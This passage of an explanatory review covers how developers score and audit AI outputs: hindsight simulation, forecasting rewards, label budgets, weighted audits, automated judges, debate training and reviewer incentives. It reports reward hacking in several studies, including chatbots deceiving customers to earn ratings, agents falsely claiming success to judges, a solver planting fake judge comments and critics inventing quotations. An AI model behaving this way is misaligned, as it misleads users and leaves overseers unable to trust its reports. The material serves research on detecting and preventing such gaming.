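The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. The participants chose from set questions, received prewritten answers and didn't spend their own money on the products. No human feedback went into training these models. In a separate check, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as a majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, which is reassuring but covers few cases.

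### If the simulation is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator can still remove the incentive to deceive, as long as the chatbot's claims don't influence it. Suppose the simulator wrongly rates 20% of unsuitable televisions as suitable, and the chatbot's reward is +1 for a satisfied customer, −1 for a disappointed one and 0 for no purchase. A lie that sells an unsuitable television then earns −0.6 on average, which is worse than the 0 for admitting that nothing fits. With immediate feedback, the same lie earns +1.

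The experiments support this to some extent. When the chatbot's own small model, rather than the 70-billion-parameter one, simulated the outcomes, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12 but was still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

But the argument applies only to attempts to mislead the evaluator about what will happen. The policy can still recommend actions whose results the simulator overrates. For example, if the simulator always passed televisions with an unspecified resolution, the chatbot could earn +1 by steering customers towards them. This is ordinary over-optimisation of a proxy, and only real outcomes can reveal it.

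A correct simulation can also leave out too much. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot trained with hindsight recommended one for $950 without mentioning a suitable one for $770. The simulated outcome covered only the product she bought, so she never learned that she had overpaid. In another version of the experiment, the evaluator saw full information about every option, which brought ratings and utility closer together.

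The simulation must also run far enough into the future. If each period's benefit lies between 0 and 1 and counts γ times as much as the one before, stopping after N periods can distort the comparison between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) ÷ (1 − γ)

With monthly periods and γ = 0.9, the limit is 9 with no hindsight, 2.5 with one year of hindsight and 0.2 with three. Simulating three years of someone's new career is much harder than simulating whether a television has 8K resolution, which takes one step and a list of features. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, multi-stage processes will need more than a simple query to a model.

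### Forecasts that come true or don't

Forecasting is the opposite case, because the true outcome is late but needs no expert to interpret it. Researchers can score a forecast with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a confident tone or flattering explanation doesn't affect them. If the event's true probability is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on the forecast and the first is smallest when p equals q, so a policy does best on average by giving its honest estimate.

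Training a model to forecast can avoid the wait by using questions whose outcomes are already known. The model makes its forecast from information published before a cutoff date, and the program scores it immediately. This works because the forecast doesn't affect the event, so the same outcome can be used to score any number of new policies. The method doesn't work for advice, because if a new policy recommends a different career, no record shows what would have happened if the person had followed it.

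*Future-as-Label* (2026) treats resolved events as a kind of verifier and reports substantial gains in accuracy and calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also trained the model to gather its own evidence, using more than 2,100 resolved questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The model could search the web, read pages and look up financial data. Several filters blocked anything published after the cutoff, because a leak would let the model earn a high reward by finding the answer instead of forecasting it.

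On 265 test questions, the trained model scored 0.254 on a "soft" variant of the Brier score, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the running cost. The saving is more impressive than the lead, which could be due to chance. If the difference between the two models' scores had a standard deviation of just 0.1 across questions, its standard error would be about 0.006, three times the gap. By then, Claude Opus 4.5 was also no longer Anthropic's strongest model.

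*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids leaks by asking about events that haven't happened yet. At 8 p.m. each day, the system collects questions that should resolve the next day, and the model answers them. At 8:30 p.m. the next day, a program looks up the results, adds the rewards to the stored answers and updates the model. Over five days, the program discarded 35.65% of questions because it couldn't find their results in time.

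Discarding unanswered questions could bias training if some results take longer to appear than others. Suppose that 40 of 100 events happen, and that the program finds no result for 5 of those 40 and for 30 of the 60 that don't happen. In the remaining 65 questions, 54% of the events happened, compared with 40% of the full set, so the model would learn to overestimate the probability of such events. Keeping the unanswered questions and adding their rewards later would reduce this bias, although those rewards would apply to answers from an older version of the policy.

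Next-day questions also teach the model little about events a year away, so live training needs some questions that take longer to resolve. *AlphaBet* (2026) gets more from each late result by using it to score forecasts made on several earlier dates. But ten forecasts of one election share one result, so they provide much less information than forecasts of ten separate events. If an unlikely candidate wins, all ten scores will favour forecasts that overrated her chances.

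## How should a limited audit budget be spent?

In a year of 2,000 hours, one expert can do 1,000 two-hour audits or 10,000 twelve-minute checks. The expert's salary could instead pay for a better automated grader. The best choice depends partly on whether the developer wants to measure the policy's quality or train on the verdicts, because a mistaken verdict does more harm when the policy can learn to exploit it.

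### How deep should each audit go?

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied the choice between many cheap labels and a few good ones. In their main experiments, the language model Llama-3 8B learned to answer yes-or-no versions of standard test questions. Correct labels cost a notional $1 each, and weak labels, which came from a much smaller and less accurate model, cost 10 cents. Llama trained on the weak labels first and then on the correct ones. The table gives the best mixture at each budget, averaged over three sets of questions.

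| Budget | Share of labels that were weak | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

When the budget is very small, a model learns less from a handful of correct labels than from ten times as many weak ones. Once it has learned most of what it can from weak labels, the money is better spent on correct ones. At $257, the best mixture was roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, with about half the money going to each kind. When the budget is large enough to train the model almost fully on correct labels, buying weak ones is a waste.

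The thresholds depend on the model. On a broad test of knowledge, 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, while 256 brought out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. Better use of existing labels also helps. With a $65 budget, putting two weakly labelled examples in each prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75%.

These experiments covered only yes-or-no classification, and the mistakes in the weak labels didn't change as the model trained. In reinforcement learning, a policy can learn to produce outputs that a hurried reviewer will wrongly approve, as Wen and colleagues' models did, so twelve-minute checks are also a proxy when a developer trains a policy on them.

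Quick checks are safer for measurement, provided that some full audits correct them. Suppose 65% of a coding agent's changes are acceptable and the developer has 400 hours to estimate that share. She could do 200 full audits, with a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, or 2,000 quick checks, with a standard error of about 1 point. But if quick reviewers approve a fifth of the unacceptable changes, their estimate will settle around 72%, however many checks they do. She could instead do 1,000 quick checks, fully audit a random 100 of the same changes, and subtract the average difference between the quick and full results from the quick estimate, as the earlier correction did with test results. This removes the bias and has a standard error of about 2.9 points.

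A cheap judgement can also answer an easier question than an audit does. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) considers two AI models that each guess the answer for every item. A comparison, in which a person says which guess is closer to the truth, costs one unit. A true label, in which the person establishes the right answer, costs more but also shows which guess is closer. If a true label costs 10 units, a budget of 1,000 units buys 100 true labels, or 50 true labels and 500 comparisons.

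Dong and colleagues prove that at least some true labels are needed. If two models guess 3 and 4, learning that 4 is closer shows only that the truth is above 3.5. It could be 3.6 or 9, so comparisons alone can't reveal an error that both models share. Whether to buy comparisons as well depends on how much they reduce the estimate's variance per dollar.

*Preference-calibrated active learning* uses a small sample with true labels to predict how useful each kind of judgement would be for each item. It then assigns each item probabilities of receiving a true label, only a comparison, or neither. It chooses the probabilities that minimise the variance of the final estimate while keeping the expected cost within budget.

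The team tested this by estimating how hedging words relate to the politeness of online requests, using guesses from GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model. They report clearly better precision than with simpler strategies. But the comparisons were computed from people's politeness scores, so they contained none of the mistakes people make when comparing. The method also estimates a statistical quantity and doesn't train a policy.

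### Which outputs should get an audit?

Random audits give an unbiased estimate of the error rate without requiring the developer to guess where the errors are, but most will find no error. Targeted audits find more errors per hour, and in training they can prevent the most harmful rewards.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied targeting for mathematics and logic questions without an answer key. A policy can write several answers to each question and treat the most common one as correct. In tests on three Qwen3 models, this improved performance at first and then made it collapse. Rewarding wrong majority answers made them more common, which produced more wrong majorities. When the team removed questions with wrong majority answers, performance stayed stable.

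A correct label is most valuable where it would change the update most. Wang and colleagues measure this with the *corrective advantage gap*:

gap = √(sum over answers of (advantage with the correct label − advantage with the majority label)²)

Suppose 10 of 16 answers agree. If they are right, the label changes nothing and the gap is 0. If all 16 answers are wrong, the label only cancels a misleading update, and the gap is 4. If the 10 are wrong but 4 of the other 6 are right, the gap is about 7.5, because the label also reinforces the correct answers. The best questions to label are therefore those the policy usually gets wrong but sometimes gets right.

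The team can't calculate the gap before buying the label, so it trained two small classifiers that take as input the policy's internal activity, the spread of its answers and their length. The first estimates how likely the majority answer is to be right. The team keeps the most reliable majority answers for training and gives less weight to those with lower estimates. The second classifier predicts the gap for the remaining questions. The team buys labels for the questions with the largest predicted gaps and discards the others.

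Choosing questions by the true gap improved performance more than any other rule the team compared. Training still collapsed with random selection and with rules that used only the spread of answers. The practical version, which bought labels for 20% of the questions, consistently beat training on majority answers alone across several model sizes and families, and came much closer to the performance of training with every label. The comparison with majority answers measures the combined value of having labels and choosing them well.

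Ye and Benton found no benefit from selecting examples for a grader, but in this case selection also determined which wrong rewards reached the policy. The saving may be smaller for expert audits, because one correct answer to a mathematics question can be used to score all 16 attempts, while a maintainer's verdict on a code change applies only to that change.

Always auditing the highest-ranked outputs also means the others are never audited. If the ranking overlooks some kind of error, the audits won't reveal it, and a classifier trained only on audits of outputs it selected won't learn to detect it.

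### How can targeted audits stay unbiased?

The developer can solve this by giving every output some chance of an audit and recording that chance before she knows the verdict. The earlier correction for single outputs still works if she divides each audited difference by that output's own chance of an audit instead of a common audit rate. The average stays right even if she guesses poorly about which outputs to audit.

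Suppose a coding agent writes 10,000 changes, of which 1,500 are errors that the tests accepted. Of these, 1,100 are among the 2,000 changes to code that has caused trouble before, and 400 are among the other 8,000. The developer audits 100 random changes from each group and finds 55 errors in the first and 5 in the second. A plain average would suggest an error rate of 30%. But each audit in the first group represents 20 changes and each audit in the second represents 80, so the estimated total is

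55 × 20 + 5 × 80 = 1,500

This is 15% of all changes, which is correct. The standard error is about 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for 200 audits drawn at random from all the changes. Random auditing would need about 316 audits to reach 2.0 points.

Too much targeting makes the estimate worse. With 190 audits in the suspicious group and 10 in the other, the standard error would rise to 5.6 points, because each audit in the second group would represent 800 changes. If audits cost the same everywhere, the most precise estimate comes from auditing each group at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of the fast signal's error in that group. In this example, that means auditing suspicious changes at a little over twice the rate of the others.

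The same weights apply in training. With 100 audits in each group, an accepted error gets a score of −19 if an audit finds it in the suspicious group and −79 if an audit finds it in the other. Targeting therefore reduces noise where errors are common and increases it where they are rare. If a maintainer opens a change because it looks wrong, there is no recorded probability to divide by, so she can still fix the change, but her verdict shouldn't enter the estimate.

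### When is a better fast signal worth the money?

If the correlation between the fast signal and the audits rises from 0.68 to 0.8, the developer needs about a third fewer audits for the same precision. On a budget of 1,000 audits at $200 each, that saves about $67,000.

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured what automated judges cost and how well they work. They tested 27 models on 1,019 runs by computer-using agents, which carry out tasks in browsers, phone apps and desktop programs. Three people labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreement. The human work took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per final label.

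Claude Opus 4.8 did best, agreeing with the human labels on 89.7% of runs. On 284 especially hard runs, its accuracy fell to 69.7%, the same as marking every run as a failure. The average judge scored 52% on those runs.

Two-thirds of all the judges' mistakes came from accepting an unfinished task. The judges relied heavily on the agent's account of its work. Removing the written reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while showing different screenshots changed only 5% to 7%. A policy trained against such a judge could therefore gain reward by learning to claim success.

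A judge with higher overall accuracy can still accept more failed runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate than Claude Haiku 4.5 (87.7% against 84.5%), but it accepted 20% of the failed runs, while Haiku accepted 13%. Haiku might be the safer judge for training, although it also rejected 19% of the successes.

Combining judges helped little, because they tended to fail on the same runs. A majority vote of the best three gained about one percentage point at several times the cost. On 99% of runs, at least one judge in the pool was right, but voting doesn't reveal which one.

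A modest training run with 200 updates and 256 attempts per update needs 51,200 verdicts. Sun and colleagues estimate the cost at about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8, $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B, a small judge they trained themselves. People working at 47 minutes per verdict would need about 40,000 hours.

OS-Shepherd-9B was trained on about 97,000 examples on which strong judges had agreed, and then with reinforcement learning aimed at false claims of success. It reached 86.1% accuracy on the full set. On the hard runs, it caught 57.6% of the failures, compared with 14.1% before this training and 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

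In a run of this size, the money saved by choosing the small judge would buy only about 20 audits at $200 each, so the stronger judge looks like good value. In a run with 5.3 million verdicts, like DeepSeek's, the saving would be about $400,000, enough for 2,000 audits. The developer might then do better using the small judge everywhere and correcting it with audits.

### Training a critic to help the judge

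A developer can also spend computation on making a judge harder to fool. In AI debate, one model argues for an answer, another argues against it, and a judge decides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the rewards.)

The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that solved competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training. In ordinary training, the judge read the solution and gave eight independent verdicts, and the reward was the share in favour. In debate training, the judge also read a short critique. The same policy learned to write both solutions and critiques, and the critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's.

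| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The larger benefit came after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, accuracy then fell while reward kept rising, but with the critic, accuracy held steady.

A developer without an answer key would struggle to stop at the right moment. To measure a two-point difference between two versions with a standard error of one point, she would need about 3,750 audits of each. A method that maintains its accuracy lets her check less often and less precisely.

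With the judge alone, the solver learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its outputs contained them. In the debate version, the solver did not do this, though it still took shortcuts.

In debate, the critic could also fool the judge. In early tests without a word limit, critiques grew long and the critic won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but such limits also prevent a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Even a critic told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them, because only attacks earned reward.

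With a weakened judge, critics often invented quotations. In that setting, letting the solver reply to the critique raised accuracy close to what the normal judge achieved with a critique alone. A critic that didn't learn during training worked no better than no critic.

Debate training also took more steps, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver. Kenton and colleagues tested it only on mathematics, where an objective answer exists. A judge may find it harder to tell sound criticism from merely persuasive criticism when the dispute is about style or values. A developer would still need audits to check whether debate worked on such tasks.

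### How can audits show that a proxy is safe to use?

A proxy that is accurate on average may still choose badly, as the earlier best-of-n selection example showed. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, therefore propose audit "licences". A licence is a statistical guarantee, based only on trusted evaluations, that a proxy will perform well enough in one use.

Suppose a coding agent writes 100 changes for each bug and submits the one with the highest proxy score. If the proxy badly overrates 1% of changes, a group of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one overrated change, which is then likely to win. To guarantee that the winner is overrated at most 1% of the time, the developer must show that the proxy overrates no more than about 0.01% of all changes. That takes about 30,000 random audits that find no overrated changes.

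She can instead repeat the whole procedure and audit only the winners. If 300 winners in a row pass, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

Ma and Zhao tested this on problems where they knew the true value of every option, such as choosing the settings of a machine-learning program. In one test, two proxies built by the same recipe overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random options. In sets of 1,000 options, the first proxy's top-rated option was never overrated, while the second's always was. Auditing the top-rated options revealed this difference, which auditing random options could not.

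The number of audits needed for a licence depends on what the licence guarantees. Showing that the top-scoring option is about as good as its score suggests took about 250 audits, while showing that the proxy rarely passes over a much better option took far more. In one difficult simulated problem with 100 options per choice and a permitted failure rate of 10%, the method that needed the fewest trusted evaluations used 600 to train the proxy and 6,742 to audit it. At two hours each, those 7,342 evaluations would take one person more than seven years of work.

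Training labels and audits couldn't replace each other. With fewer than 400 training labels, no number of audits was enough to earn the licence, and better training couldn't reduce the number of audits needed below 5,990. Labelling the options that the proxy scored highest raised the number of labels needed from 600 to 1,800, because the proxy learned too little about the other options. The test is cautious and can overstate the real failure rate several times over.

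Correcting a faulty proxy required the opposite strategy. When Ma and Zhao deliberately inflated some of a perfect proxy's scores, checking the highest-scored options first restored the licence after 50 to 530 corrections, whereas 6,400 random corrections did not.

A licence expires when the proxy is retrained or the source of the options changes. During training, that source is the policy, which changes with every update. In one of Ma and Zhao's tests, a renewal took 120 audits. If each audit took two hours, weekly renewal would occupy six people full-time. Licences are therefore better suited to a fixed proxy that selects among a finished policy's outputs than to one that supplies rewards during training. Ma and Zhao also leave open how to certify a policy update, where one mistaken choice affects later ones.

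### How can auditors stay accurate?

Many reviewers now see an AI system's suggested verdict before they give their own. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, explain why this can make careful checking unprofitable. If the AI is wrong with probability p and the reviewer catches a fraction q of its mistakes, then

accuracy of the final verdict = 1 − p(1 − q)

When the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who approves every suggestion is right 99% of the time. A perfect reviewer is right only one percentage point more often, so pay based on accuracy barely distinguishes the two.

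Suppose careful checking costs a reviewer $20 worth of effort per task and catches every mistake. If the AI is wrong with probability p, a payment of R for each correct verdict earns a careful reviewer p × R more per task, on average, than one who approves everything. To cover the effort, the payment must be at least $200 if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and $2,000 if it is wrong 1% of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that the necessary payment grows without limit as p approaches zero under any scheme based only on correctness. Bonuses for high accuracy and random spot checks have the same problem, because the AI is usually right on the spot-checked tasks too.

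Their solution is to plant "sentinel" tasks in which the AI's suggestion is deliberately wrong and the employer knows the right answer. A reviewer who catches the mistake earns a bonus. If 5% of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is $400, a careful reviewer earns an extra $20 per task on average, enough to cover the effort of checking no matter how accurate the AI becomes.

An employer can make sentinels by altering the AI's suggestions or by reusing mistakes that reviewers caught in the past. Altered suggestions are easy to produce but may look unnatural, and reviewers who recognise them will check only those. Past mistakes look more natural but are in limited supply.

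The theory assumes reviewers weigh pay against effort, and it doesn't measure how much accuracy real reviewers lose. A maintainer who cares about her project has other reasons to read carefully. But even a conscientious reviewer with too little time has to choose which suggestions to check, and if the AI is very reliable, she has little reason to check any particular one.

Missed errors matter because the correction treats audit results as the truth. In the earlier example, 80% of changes pass the tests and 15% are accepted errors. The table shows what happens if reviewers miss some of those errors but never reject good work.

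| Accepted errors that reviewers miss | Estimated share of acceptable changes | Average corrected score of an accepted error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 0 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 72.5% | 0.5 |

The last column matters most for training. If honest attempts at a difficult bug succeed 30% of the time and reviewers recognise every honest failure, those attempts receive an average score of 0.3. A trick that fools the tests every time and reviewers half the time receives 0.5, so training favours the trick even with the correction in place. More audits reduce the random error in these scores but leave the bias unchanged.

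Sentinels, or planted errors, can help measure that bias. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the developer can divide the measured rate of accepted errors by 0.8, which corrects a measured 12% to the true 15%. This works only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If the true rate is 15% but reviewers miss half of the real errors, the measured rate is 7.5%, and dividing by 0.8 gives only 9.4%.

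A second reviewer is another remedy, but adding one halves the number of changes a budget covers. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of accepted errors, independently of the other, and one rejection is enough to reject a change. With 200 reviews to spend, the typical error of the estimate is 3.8 percentage points with one reviewer per change and 3.6 with two, so the second reviewer hardly helps. With 1,000 reviews, the figures are 3.2 and 1.7, because bias is now the larger problem. But if both reviewers see the same AI suggestion, they may miss the same errors, and the second review would then add little.
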